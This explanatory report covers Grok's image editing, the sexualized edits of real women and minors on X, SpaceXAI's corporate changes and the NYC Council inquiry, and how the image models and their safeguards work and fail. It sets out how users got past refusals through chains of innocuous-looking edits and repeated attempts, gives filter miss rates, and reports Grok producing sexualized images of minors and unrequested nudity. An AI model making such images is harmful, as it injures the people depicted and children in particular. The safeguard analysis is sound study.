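# Grok's image generation and editing, and New York City's dispute with SpaceXAI in 2026

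## Grok, SpaceXAI and the New York City Council

Grok is an AI chatbot that answers questions, writes text, and makes pictures and short videos. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in 2023. People use it on its own website and apps, and inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controls. Starting in late December 2025, X users had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to sexualize them, and the results spread widely on the network. xAI announced restrictions in January 2026, but these did not fully stop the practice.

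New York City's legislature, the City Council, began examining the company only in September, as one of five AI developers in a general inquiry into AI safety. By then, Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI, and xAI had changed its name to SpaceXAI. The company did not attend the Council's October 5 hearing, but testified on October 16 under a subpoena, an order to testify that a court can enforce. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* quotes the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, calling the testimony "simply unacceptable."

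### How Grok is tied to X

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a disclosure document for investors prepared ahead of the company's public share sale, uses "Grok" for a family of AI models and "Imagine" for the system that generates images and video. Most people call both of them Grok. The document describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for the company's AI, meaning that posts on X supply Grok with material and X gives Grok's output an audience. SpaceX also reports a single figure for daily activity that combines people's exchanges with Grok and the posts, replies and reposts on X.

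Because Grok is tied to X, a user can ask it for a picture in a public reply, and Grok posts the result in the same thread, where everyone can see it, including the person in the photograph. Other people don't see a picture made in a private app until the user shares it.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

For its first two years, xAI was a separate company from X. It bought X's parent, X Holdings Corp., in a deal that took effect on March 28, 2025, according to SpaceX. So when the sexualized images spread on X that December, one holding company owned both the social network and Grok's developer.

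SpaceX then bought the holding company, effective February 2, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that SpaceX had not disclosed the terms. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a business with billions of dollars in debt, little revenue compared with SpaceX's, and growing trouble with regulators over the sexualized images. By April, SpaceX was warning prospective investors that inquiries into the images could lead to lawsuits and government action, and could shut it out of some markets, as had already happened. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quoted the warning from SpaceX's filing.

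SpaceX went public on June 12 and raised $75 billion. Four days later, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's IPO filing had omitted the departure of xAI's co-founders after the February deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

xAI's account on X announced the name SpaceXAI on July 6, 2026, in a post that Gizmodo (2026) reproduced, five months after SpaceX became the company's owner. The company was therefore still called xAI at the time of the winter's sexualized images and the January restrictions, but was called SpaceXAI throughout its exchange with the City Council. On October 4, the day before the Council's first hearing, an X user asked Musk about renaming the unit SpaceXSI, for "super intelligence," the term President Trump prefers to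 "artificial intelligence." Musk answered "Yes, we will make that change" but gave no date, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

These names don't identify the legal entity that operates Grok, and the best public evidence is the contract that users accept. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force from June of that year, people who used Grok's website and apps contracted with X.AI LLC, a Nevada company. After SpaceX's purchase, X.AI LLC was still the contracting party in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers, effective April 10, and in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, dated May 12. By October 27, the contracting party was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, also a Nevada company, with its main office in Austin, Texas, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026).

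Those terms do not cover Grok on X, where users accept X's terms instead. A New Yorker who alters a photograph in the Grok app is under a different contract from one who uses the same technology on X. Regulators have therefore had to choose whom to target. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead privacy regulator in the European Union, directed its inquiry at X's Irish company, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). The City Council addressed its subpoena to Musk and SpaceX's AI unit, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of CNBC reporting, *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026).

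### The image features in order of release

Grok's image features began with text-to-image generation, which makes a new picture from a written description alone. Image editing changes a photograph that the user supplies, following a written instruction, and keeps the rest of the photograph recognizable. Editing puts private people at risk more directly, because the user needs only a photograph of the person.

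xAI added image generation to Grok with the release of Grok-2 on August 13, 2024. Notebookcheck reported that the feature used Flux.1, a text-to-image model from another developer, Black Forest Labs. Two days later Goldman (2024), writing for Fortune, tried it on politicians. Grok produced Barack Obama in a coffin and Joe Biden kneeling before Donald Trump, but would not put Kamala Harris in handcuffs. Grok therefore had some limits, though it is hard to see a rule that would explain them. Goldman also noted that other freely available tools could make all of these pictures, but that Grok was different because it was on one of the world's most powerful communication platforms.

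Some users found Aurora, xAI's own image model, in Grok's menu around December 7, 2024, but by the afternoon of Sunday, December 8, it had gone and Flux was back, according to Engadget's *Grok's new 'Aurora' image generator is back* (2024). X had made Grok free to use, within limits, a few days earlier. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) made the launch official on December 9 and advertised the model's photorealism. The Decoder (2024) noted two details that look more important now than they did then. xAI promoted Aurora's realistic portraits of famous people, while Google's and OpenAI's generators would not produce images of Musk. Aurora also accepted pictures as well as text, which made direct editing possible, and X planned to offer editing of uploaded images soon afterwards.

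In 2025, Grok Imagine brought video as well as still images, and a "spicy" setting for racier output. The setting was public by August 2025, when a coalition of consumer groups asked for an investigation into it. Winters (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, referred to that request in a letter the following January urging officials to investigate xAI. SpaceX later listed the setting as a risk in a filing for investors. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, the filing grouped it with modes "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs."

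In December 2025, X added a button to pictures in the feed that let users alter someone else's posted photograph with a written instruction. Editing was already possible, but the button meant users no longer had to save a stranger's photograph and upload it elsewhere. A surge of sexualized images followed within days. Privacy International dates the scandal from January 2026, when most governments and newspapers took notice, and says the images were made from "ordinary photos posted online."

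### What the terms for these images mean

A *sexualized image* presents a person in a sexual way, with or without nudity. An *intimate image* is a narrower legal category. Statutes define it differently, but most require nudity or sexual conduct. *Nonconsensual* means that the real person shown did not give permission for someone to make or share the image. Permission from the photographer or the person who typed the instruction is not enough, and posting a photograph of oneself does not mean agreeing to an altered version.

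Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself in a suit, and a stranger has Grok replace the suit with a bikini. The new picture is a nonconsensual sexualized image because it presents her in a sexual way without her agreement. But it contains no nudity or sexual act, so it is not an intimate image under a statute that requires one or the other, however humiliating she finds it. A researcher who counts sexualized images will therefore arrive at a much larger total than a prosecutor who counts intimate ones, and both counts may be correct.

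*Child sexual abuse material*, or CSAM, is sexual imagery of a person under 18, including AI-generated imagery where the law so provides. Consent is irrelevant because a child cannot give it. The boundary can be hard to draw. One of the reports Winters cited, published by Reuters on January 2, described safeguard lapses in Grok that had led to images of minors in minimal clothing. Whether such an image is CSAM depends on the statute and on exactly what the image shows.

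SpaceX's filing makes a similar distinction. According to The Star, it refers to allegations of "nonconsensual explicit images or content representing children in sexualized contexts." That description covers sexualized content representing children but only explicit images of adults, so it would probably exclude the image of the woman in the bikini.

### What the City Council is

The New York City Council is the city's legislature. Its 51 members pass local laws, which normally go to the mayor to sign or veto, and hold hearings to oversee city government and gather facts for legislation. Much of this work happens in committees. The Committee on Technology, which Council member Carmen De La Rosa chairs, held the October 16 hearing with Menin, according to The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026). For the October 5 hearing, the Council used a Committee of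 the Whole, a rare format that brings all 51 members together.

The Council can also compel testimony. If a company ignores a subpoena, the Council can ask the New York State Supreme Court, which despite its name is the state's main trial court, to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*). Tissera (2026) reported in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* that the subpoena to SpaceXAI was Menin's first as Speaker.

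The Council does not license AI companies, inspect their models or approve their products. As Stan described it, Menin's proposal, one of the bills before the Council in the autumn, would forbid companies to sell or deploy an AI system in the city without third-party validation. Until such a bill becomes law, the Council can question a company, publicize its answers and legislate, but it cannot penalize a company just for giving unsatisfactory answers. By contrast, the European Commission and the Irish Data Protection Commission opened investigations of X under existing laws. Privacy International lists several governments that investigated Grok, demanded takedowns or temporarily blocked it.

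The Council's inquiry also started from concerns broader than images. The letter that set its scope listed risks to "public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability, privacy, consumers and businesses," according to Stan. Sexualized images could fit under privacy or consumers, but the list does not single them out. The same inquiry covered Anthropic, which is known for its text and coding models.

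### The year 2026 in outline

- **January 2:** Reuters reports on safeguard lapses in Grok and images of minors in minimal clothing.
- **January:** xAI announces restrictions on Grok's image features.
- **February 2:** SpaceX's purchase of xAI, and with it X, takes effect.
- **February:** Ireland's Data Protection Commission opens its inquiry into X over Grok.
- **April 24:** Reuters reveals SpaceX's warning to investors about inquiries into the images.
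- **June 12:** SpaceX lists its shares on the stock market.
- **July 6:** xAI takes the name SpaceXAI.
- **September 15–17:** Menin writes to five AI companies and asks them to testify.
- **September 28:** The Council subpoenas SpaceXAI.
- **October 4:** Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI.
- **October 5:** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testify, and SpaceXAI does not appear.
- **October 13:** The Council announces that SpaceXAI has agreed to testify, as Bot Mutiny recorded.
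- **October 16:** The company testifies, an appearance that CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) covered, and Menin rejects the testimony.
- **October 27:** New terms of service take effect for Grok's website and apps under the name SpaceXSI.

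## How a prompt becomes a new or altered picture

Grok's image models compute a new picture from statistical patterns in the images and text that xAI used for training. They do not look up a picture that fits the request or paste pieces of old pictures together. When a user supplies a photograph, the model uses that in the computation too.

### From words to pixels

xAI appears to have publicly explained the workings of only one image model, Aurora, from December 2024, and did so in a few sentences. It described Aurora as "an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network trained to predict the next token" in mixed sequences of text and images. A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word in text, or a code for a small patch of a picture. An autoregressive model produces tokens one at a time, basing each on all the earlier ones. A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks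 and sends each token through only a few of them, which saves computing power.

xAI did not say how Aurora turns pictures into tokens, but researchers have published models built on the same principle. *ARM* (2026) describes one with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It both generates and edits images by predicting the next token.

Suppose a user asks such a model for "a lighthouse in the snow." The software first splits the sentence into tokens and replaces each with a number. The model then has to fill a grid. If the finished picture is 1,024 pixels on each side and each image token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, the grid has 64 rows of 64 tokens, or 4,096 in all. For each position the model chooses from a fixed list of codes, perhaps 16,384 of them. (These sizes are typical of published research models, and xAI has not given its own.)

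Starting at the top left, the model computes a probability for every code on the list, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and moves to the next position. The probability of a whole picture is the product of all these steps:

P(picture | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(t₄₀₉₆ | prompt, t₁, …, t₄₀₉₅)

Here t₁ is the first image token, and the bar means "given." The prompt appears in every term, so it influences every patch. Because the choice is random, the same prompt gives a different lighthouse each time.

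Finally, another network, the decoder, turns the grid of codes into pixels. At the sizes above, the codes take up about 7 kilobytes and the uncompressed picture about 3 megabytes. The decoder therefore supplies most of the fine detail, such as the grain of the snow, from patterns it learned in training. Some newer designs avoid the fixed list. *NextStep-1* (2025), for example, uses continuous tokens, which are sets of numbers that can take any value.

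Diffusion, the other main method, starts with a full frame of random noise. In training, developers add noise to real pictures, and the network learns to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, the network estimates the noise in the frame, removes some of it, and repeats this many times, with the prompt guiding each pass. The whole picture sharpens together, whereas an autoregressive model like the one above finishes one patch before it starts the next. Flux.1, the outside model behind Grok's first pictures, is a diffusion model. The difference matters little for misuse, since developers have built capable photo editors with both methods.

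### What xAI has and has not published

xAI said that it trained Aurora on "billions of examples from the internet," but it did not name the sources. Aurora itself lasted only until July 2025. xAI then replaced it with Grok Imagine, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. The new model was better at editing, and in particular at keeping the face in the original photograph recognizable.

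It is not publicly clear whether Grok Imagine is still autoregressive. SpaceXAI released its current image model in August 2026 and announced it under the company's old name. The announcement, xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026), covers features and rankings, including second place for both generation and editing on the Arena leaderboards, but gives neither the model's architecture nor its training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for a competing product, has a section on the model's data and training. SpaceXAI does not seem to have published an equivalent for its image models. Outsiders can explain how models of this kind work, but they cannot check, for example, how many pictures of nude people were in Grok's training data.

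### How an edit works

Suppose a man posts a photograph of himself at a bus stop in a gray raincoat, and a friend types "make the raincoat yellow." In a design like Aurora's, the edit would go roughly like this:

1. The software collects the photograph and the instruction. On X, the photograph may already be in the thread.
2. It turns the instruction into a handful of text tokens.
3. An encoder, which does the decoder's job in reverse, turns the photograph into a grid of 4,096 image tokens. The software puts these in the same sequence as the instruction.
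4. The model predicts a second grid of 4,096 tokens for the new picture. For the patches that show the bus shelter, the most probable codes are close to those in the photograph, because the instruction does not mention the shelter. The same goes for the man's face and the way he is standing. At the raincoat, the word "yellow" makes yellow codes much more probable, while the folds and shadows still follow the photograph.
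5. The decoder turns the new grid into pixels.
6. Grok delivers the picture, publicly or privately depending on where the friend made the request.

Developers commonly train a model to edit pictures by giving it examples that each contain a picture, an instruction, and the picture after the change. If only the raincoat differs between the two pictures, the model scores best by reproducing everything else. *ARM* adds a further training stage that uses feedback on which results people prefer, for both edits and new pictures. xAI has not described how it trained its own models to edit.

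The model produces every patch of the photograph again, including those the user did not ask to change, so small details can shift, such as the lettering on the bus stop or the shape of an ear. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns developers that this can happen with OpenAI's own model, and advises them to paste the edit into the original picture if part of it must stay identical. Image 2.0 has a "magic wand" that changes only the region the user points at.

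After adding the yellow raincoat, the friend can edit the new picture again, perhaps to add a hat and then sunshine. xAI's *Image Editing*, a page of instructions for software developers, recommends using each result as the input for the next edit. People have used the same technique to sexualize photographs. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied public exchanges with Grok on X and found that users often produced sexualized pictures through a series of small changes to clothing, pose or background, many of which looked innocuous on their own.

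A request to replace the raincoat with a swimsuit would go through the same six steps. Changing clothes is an ordinary use of a photo editor. SpaceXAI cannot block it entirely without removing much of what customers want, so its safeguards have to distinguish acceptable clothing changes from unacceptable ones.

### Why the model need not have seen the person before

In text-to-image generation, a recognizable face has to come from training. Grok could draw Joe Biden from a written prompt because the internet has many captioned pictures of him. If a user types the name of a private person with few pictures online, the model has no face to connect with the name and will produce an unrelated one.

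Editing removes that limit because the request includes a photograph of the face. One ordinary photograph is enough, since the model needs only general patterns from training: how faces look from different angles, how cloth hangs, and what bodies look like.

This is why the usual defenses against AI training do not prevent edits. When X introduced its editing button, some artists hoped to protect their work with Glaze and Nightshade, programs that alter a picture slightly to make it less useful as training data. PiunikaWeb (2025) explained that these programs do not stop an edit because Grok takes the single picture directly as its input. X's privacy settings let users keep their posts out of training, but they also do not stop someone else from giving Grok one of those posts with an instruction.

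The model invents whatever the photograph does not show. If a user has Grok remove someone's clothes, the result joins that person's real face to a body guessed from other people's bodies. The person in the photograph may know that the picture is false, but an acquaintance may not. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada treated such a picture as the person's personal information, even if what it shows is untrue, because it appears to be about that specific individual. The better a model preserves faces, the more convincing the false picture becomes. The improvement that xAI made in July 2025 would help someone who wants to humiliate a classmate as well as someone who wants a professional headshot.

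### Where people can use it

Grok's image features are available in several places, with different rules on who can use them and who sees the result.

| Entry point | Who can use it | Whose photograph | Public by default? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagging @Grok in a reply on X | Paying X subscribers (everyone, within daily limits, until January 2026) | Any in the thread or attached to the reply | Yes |
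| "Edit Image" button on X | Any X user, including free accounts when last tested in March 2026 | Almost any posted on X | No, but the user can post the result |
| Photo editor for new posts on X | Users of X's iPhone app, with Android to follow | Any the user is about to post | Only once the user posts it |
| Imagine tab | People with an xAI account, with limited free use | Any the user uploads | No |
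| Chat on Grok's website and apps | People with an xAI account, with limited free use | Any the user uploads | No |
| Developer interface | Paying developers, and through them the users of their apps | Any file or web address the developer supplies | No, the result goes to the developer's software |

#### Tagging Grok in a reply

xAI operates the @Grok account on X and told the Canadian investigators that the account is "in many ways" like any other user's. Someone tags @Grok in a reply and writes an instruction, without any involvement from the person who posted the original photograph.

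On January 9, 2026, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The separate Grok app still generated images for free. Two months later, Weatherbed's *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos* (2026) found that subscribers could still edit other people's photos by tagging Grok's account, unless the person who posted the photo had turned on a new blocking option.

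#### The editing button

The button appears when a user moves the pointer over a picture on X's website, and X's mobile app offers the same choice when the user presses and holds a picture. Elon Musk promoted the feature with a video of someone adding two children to a photograph of a couple. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that X did not notify people when someone edited their pictures and gave them no way to opt out. Some users posted animated GIFs instead, because the button does not appear on them. But Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025) pointed out that a viewer can still take a screenshot of a GIF and upload that.

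Reports differ on where the results went. PiunikaWeb wrote at the launch that X posted them as replies. The Privacy Commissioner, who had written answers from both companies, found that the button sent users to Grok's own website, where they could download the picture or choose to post it on X. The Commissioner's account is probably more reliable, and Weatherbed's test in March fits it. The Verge, a technology news site, posted a picture from one account, and when Weatherbed used the option from a separate free account, the picture opened in the Grok app.

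In the winter of 2025–26, the pictures that appeared directly in public threads came from the tagged @Grok account, not from the button. The companies told the Commissioner that users had got around the safeguards by prompting @Grok. The account could already edit photographs in the spring of 2025, months before the button existed.

#### Other editing tools on X

In April 2026 X added Grok to the photo editor that people use while writing a post, according to Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*. The user types a change, such as hanging the picture in a museum, and sees the result before posting it. The picture doesn't have to be the user's own. X also has a private chat with Grok, where other people can see a result only if the user sends them a link.

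#### The Imagine tab, the website and the apps

Grok's own website and apps require an xAI account, though people can sign in through X. Users can ask for a picture in the ordinary chat or in the Imagine tab, a separate workspace for images and video. In August 2026, free users could still make an occasional picture, and fuller access came with X's paid subscriptions, according to tbreak's *Grok Imagine 2.0*.

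Image 2.0 accepts up to five pictures in one request, so a user can combine a person from one photograph with clothes or a room from another. Fontana and colleagues found similar requests on X, where people attached a picture of a person and one of a costume and asked Grok to transfer the outfit. The written instruction in such requests may contain nothing sexual.

Unless the user shares a link to the result, the person in the photograph is unlikely to learn of the edit.

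#### The developer interface

Other companies can build Grok's image models into their own products. According to xAI's *Image Overview*, last updated in May 2026, a request can produce up to ten pictures, an edit can use up to three source photographs, and images are subject to a content policy review. The charge for an edit covers both the source photograph and the resulting picture.

A developer can send the photograph as a file or give its public web address. In the documentation's example, a few lines of code send a photograph and the instruction "Render this as a pencil sketch with detailed shading." The edited picture goes back to the developer's program, which determines who sees it. People who use that program may not know that Grok is involved.

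### What changes when the generator is part of the network

According to Fontana and colleagues, making and spreading a sexualized picture of a real person took four separate steps before Grok: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private, and publishing it somewhere else. Tagging Grok combines these steps because the tool is already on the network, the photograph is in the thread or attached to the reply, and generating the picture also publishes it.

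Each of the old steps took effort, and the time between making a picture and publishing it gave people a chance to reconsider. On X, the instruction also appears next to the result, so other users can copy wording that worked.

Replying publicly by default makes sense for most of what people ask Grok, but it works badly for altered photographs, where the person with the most to lose may not be in the conversation. Earlier research cited by Fontana and colleagues found that people on X mainly used Grok to look things up, check facts and argue. A visible answer to a disputed claim can help everyone reading. Fontana and colleagues collected 2,039,067 public conversations with Grok in February and March 2026, and 51,477 of them, or about 2.5%, included a picture it had generated.

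Outsiders can also count abusive pictures posted publicly on X, but not those made privately on xAI's website and apps. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful deepfakes the website and apps had produced. Most of the public evidence therefore concerns pictures on X, and the number of similar pictures made privately is unknown.

Combining Grok with X also makes it less clear who is legally responsible for a picture. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that regulators had generally not held social networks responsible for unlawful material that their users posted. With a tagged request, however, a user writes the instruction, but the developer's own account posts the picture. The investigation that the European Union opened in January 2026 therefore examines whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's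 functions into X, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

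## Where safeguards can act and how they fail

A developer can act against forbidden pictures at seven points, from choosing the training data to removing a picture that someone has reported. Each safeguard uses different information, so each tends to make different mistakes.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What the developer or software decides | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-data filter | Pictures and captions collected for training | Whether to train on them | The model combines lawful material into a forbidden picture |
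| Refusal training | The request and the conversation so far | Whether to comply, refuse or make something milder | An abusive request looks innocent |
| Prompt filter | The written instruction | Whether to start generating | Only the photograph makes the instruction abusive |
| Photograph check | The supplied photograph | Whether it shows a real person, a minor or a public figure | A wrong guess about age, or a face on no list |
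| Output filter | The finished picture | Whether to show it | The picture looks ordinary, but the person never agreed to it |
| Account or place limit | Payment, stated age, location | Which features to offer | Abusers qualify, and harmless users do not |
| Removal after a report | A complaint and the picture | Whether to take it down | Removal comes after people have seen and copied it |

### The rules behind the safeguards

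All of these safeguards need a rule about what to forbid, and xAI's rule has become more specific. Its acceptable use policy that took effect in January 2025 prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner," violating a person's privacy, and sexualizing or exploiting children (xAI, 2025). It did not mention undressing anyone. A stranger who had Grok replace a woman's suit with a bikini could plausibly have argued that the result was not pornographic.

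That argument would be harder to make under the current policy, in force since August 14, 2026. The policy forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context" (SpaceXAI, 2026). The company can suspend or close violators' accounts, and it reports suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. The policy also forbids getting around safeguards without the company's written consent, unless the user belongs to an official red team, a group that tests a system by attacking it. Independent researchers may therefore have to break the rules to measure how often the filters fail.

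xAI's risk framework, a separate document, mostly concerns other dangers. In the version dated December 31, 2025, when the surge of sexualized images was already under way, xAI (2025) described its "most basic safeguard" as training and instructing its models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent and risk severe harm. The next June, xAI (2026) named four primary risk domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Sexual imagery is not one of them, although xAI wrote that it may assess other risks. In its list of safeguards, the only filters are classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Frameworks of this kind exist mainly for catastrophic risks, so the omission does not show that the company lacks filters for sexual images. It does mean that the framework gives no test or threshold for them.

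### What the model learns and what it refuses

The earliest safeguard is to keep certain pictures out of the training data. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that the company uses keyword rules and classifiers (models that sort material into categories) to avoid or remove content that may be illegal. The training data includes more than a billion images, some from X. But the summary covers Grok 4.5 and 4.6, which answer in text. SpaceXAI does not seem to have described any filtering of the data used to train its image model.

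A model trained without any illegal pictures could still generate sexual images of children, because it can learn what children look like from family photographs and what naked adults look like from lawful pornography, then combine the two. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove a whole subject from the training data, such as all nudity, which would make the model worse at figure drawing and medical illustration. Removing nudity still would not stop users from editing photographs to put people in bikinis, because pictures of swimwear are lawful and extremely common.

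Developers also train models to refuse some requests. xAI published the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a summary of the model's tests and safeguards, about a month before X introduced its editing button. The company wrote that it trained Grok on examples of good responses to both harmless and harmful requests. It wanted the model to refuse when a user clearly intended to break the law, "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries." In a test with several thousand forbidden prompts in six languages, Grok 4.1 still answered 5% to 7%, depending on the version.

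Later results look better. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.93% of harmful requests in general and 0.00% in a separate child-safety test. But Grok 4.6 can take in images and produces only text, so these figures do not measure how often Grok's image model makes forbidden pictures.

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in chat may not be as reliable when it makes images. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 for ordinary harmful requests in chat, but 0.30 on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment as an agent. A chat model also uses a tool when it passes a request to an image generator, but xAI has not published a refusal rate for that step.

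System prompts, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's request, can also steer refusals. According to Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, a summary of a news report, xAI gave Grok's safety rules "the highest priority," above any other instructions, but Grok was also to presume good intent. This presumption spares harmless users from suspicion but lets ambiguous requests through. A short request rarely shows what the user intends and almost never shows whether the person in the photograph has consented.

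Training can reduce how often an image model produces forbidden pictures. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to produce such pictures in several categories, including violence and sexual content. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the pictures broke OpenAI's rules before any filter acted. The figure was 6.7% in "thinking" mode, where OpenAI had trained the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one.

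### Checks before the picture exists

A prompt filter is usually a classifier that scores the written request and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. According to the Grok 4.1 card, xAI had input filters for several sensitive subjects, including CSAM. The card gives miss rates only for restricted biology and chemistry, and xAI published none for CSAM. The filter missed 3% of the biology requests and almost none of the chemistry requests. When the prompts also contained instructions meant to mislead it, it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry requests. The card does not mention a filter for sexualized images of adults.

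By August 2026, SpaceXAI was using filters for CSAM and other severe harms with Grok 4.6 on "some deployment surfaces," which it did not name. Grok's image interface for developers can also block requests. Comfy, which offers other companies' image models through its own software, documents a field in Grok's response that gives the reason when "input moderation" has blocked one. SpaceXAI has not publicly explained what that moderation is meant to block.

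In OpenAI's test, the prompt filter would have caught 77.2% of the requests behind forbidden pictures in standard mode, but only 47.8% in thinking mode. This is probably because the model had already made the most obvious requests safe, which left the filter with the harder ones.

For an edit, the developer can also check the photograph. There are three things it might want to know:

- **Is this a real person?** AI-generated portraits can look like photographs, and a heavily filtered selfie can look generated. If the developer treats every realistic face as real, it protects more people but also restricts edits of invented characters.
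- **Is this a minor?** Software can only estimate age from appearance, and the estimate is least useful near 18, where it matters most. A developer can treat anyone who looks younger than, say, 25 as a child, but then many adults cannot edit their own pictures.
- **Is this a public figure?** Software can compare the face with a list of famous people. This does nothing for a private person, whose face is on no list. Fontana and colleagues found that private individuals made up 22.7% of the people targeted in the sexualized edits they identified on X.

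None of these checks establishes consent. A woman editing her own holiday photograph and a stranger editing the same photograph supply identical files.

Known images of child sexual abuse are easier to recognize. Child-protection organizations keep lists of their hashes, or digital fingerprints, and a developer can compare every upload with them. According to OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a survivor of child sexual abuse has sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok used real images of her abuse to generate new ones and that the company failed to implement safeguards. If users uploaded those images and a hash list included them, a check at upload could have blocked the request.

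Other developers say they check images that users upload. OpenAI's monitor checks all text and images that go into its generator, and Google checks both uploaded and generated images against its safety filters, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. SpaceXAI's developer guide, xAI's *Image & Video Overview* (last updated November 17, 2026), explains how to supply photographs for editing but does not mention any check for real people, minors or public figures.

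### Checks on the finished picture

An output filter checks the image after the model generates it and before the user sees it. It can catch problems that a prompt filter cannot, such as nudity the user didn't request. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), Grok generated nude images of Taylor Swift in August 2025 without being asked for nudity.

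OpenAI's image filter caught 87.3% of the forbidden pictures in standard mode and 76.9% in thinking mode. xAI has published much less about its safeguards. Its *Imagine Overview* tells developers that pictures go through a content policy review, but does not explain whether software or people carry out the review, what it checks for or how often it misses violations. People do review some of Grok's output. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reports that some xAI workers told reporters they had come across AI-generated CSAM in their work.

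### What a second filter adds

A filter that catches 95% of requests for forbidden pictures can still miss many when users send a large number of requests. In a hypothetical case, users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 5%, or 50,000, seek a forbidden picture. The filter lets 2,500 of those through. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 950,000 requests, it refuses 9,500 lawful ones.

Adding a second filter of the same strength might help a great deal or not at all:

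forbidden pictures that get through = F × m₁ × m₂

F is the number of forbidden requests, m₁ is the share that the first filter misses, and m₂ is the share *of those misses* that the second filter also misses. If the two filters' errors are independent, m₂ is 5%, and 50,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 125 pictures get through. If the second filter misses exactly the same cases as the first, m₂ is 100% and the total is still 2,500.

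| | Forbidden pictures that get through | Lawful requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One filter | 2,500 | 9,500 |
| Two filters, independent errors | 125 | 18,905 |
| Two filters, identical errors | 2,500 | 9,500 |

OpenAI's results show where a real pair of filters falls between these extremes. In standard mode, the test produced 685 forbidden pictures. The prompt filter missed 156 of them and the image filter missed 87. If the errors had been independent, about 20 pictures would have escaped both filters (156 × 87 ÷ 685), and 27 did. In thinking mode, independent errors would have let through about 56 of the 464 forbidden pictures, and 58 got through. The filters' errors were therefore close to independent, probably because one filter works mainly from words and the other from pixels. Two filters that both check the prompt would be more likely to miss the same pictures.

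These rates were measured under deliberate attack on OpenAI's product, across all kinds of forbidden content. They do not measure how well Grok's filters work, or how well any filter handles sexualized edits in particular. SpaceXAI could run the same test on its own image model and publish the results.

The invented example also counts each request once, but a real user can try again. If a filter missed 5% of forbidden requests at random, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Developers therefore have good reason to watch for accounts with repeated refusals as well as judge each request separately.

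### The cost to lawful users

In the example with one filter, the software blocks 57,000 requests, and one in six of those is lawful. That share is much higher when abuse is rare. If only 0.1% of the million requests were for a forbidden picture, the same filter would correctly block 950 requests and wrongly block 9,990, so more than nine in ten blocked requests would be lawful.

If developers set a stricter threshold, a filter misses fewer harmful images but blocks more acceptable ones, and a looser threshold does the opposite. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes several settings that customers can choose from, the strictest of which filters out the most images. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier or more information about the request.

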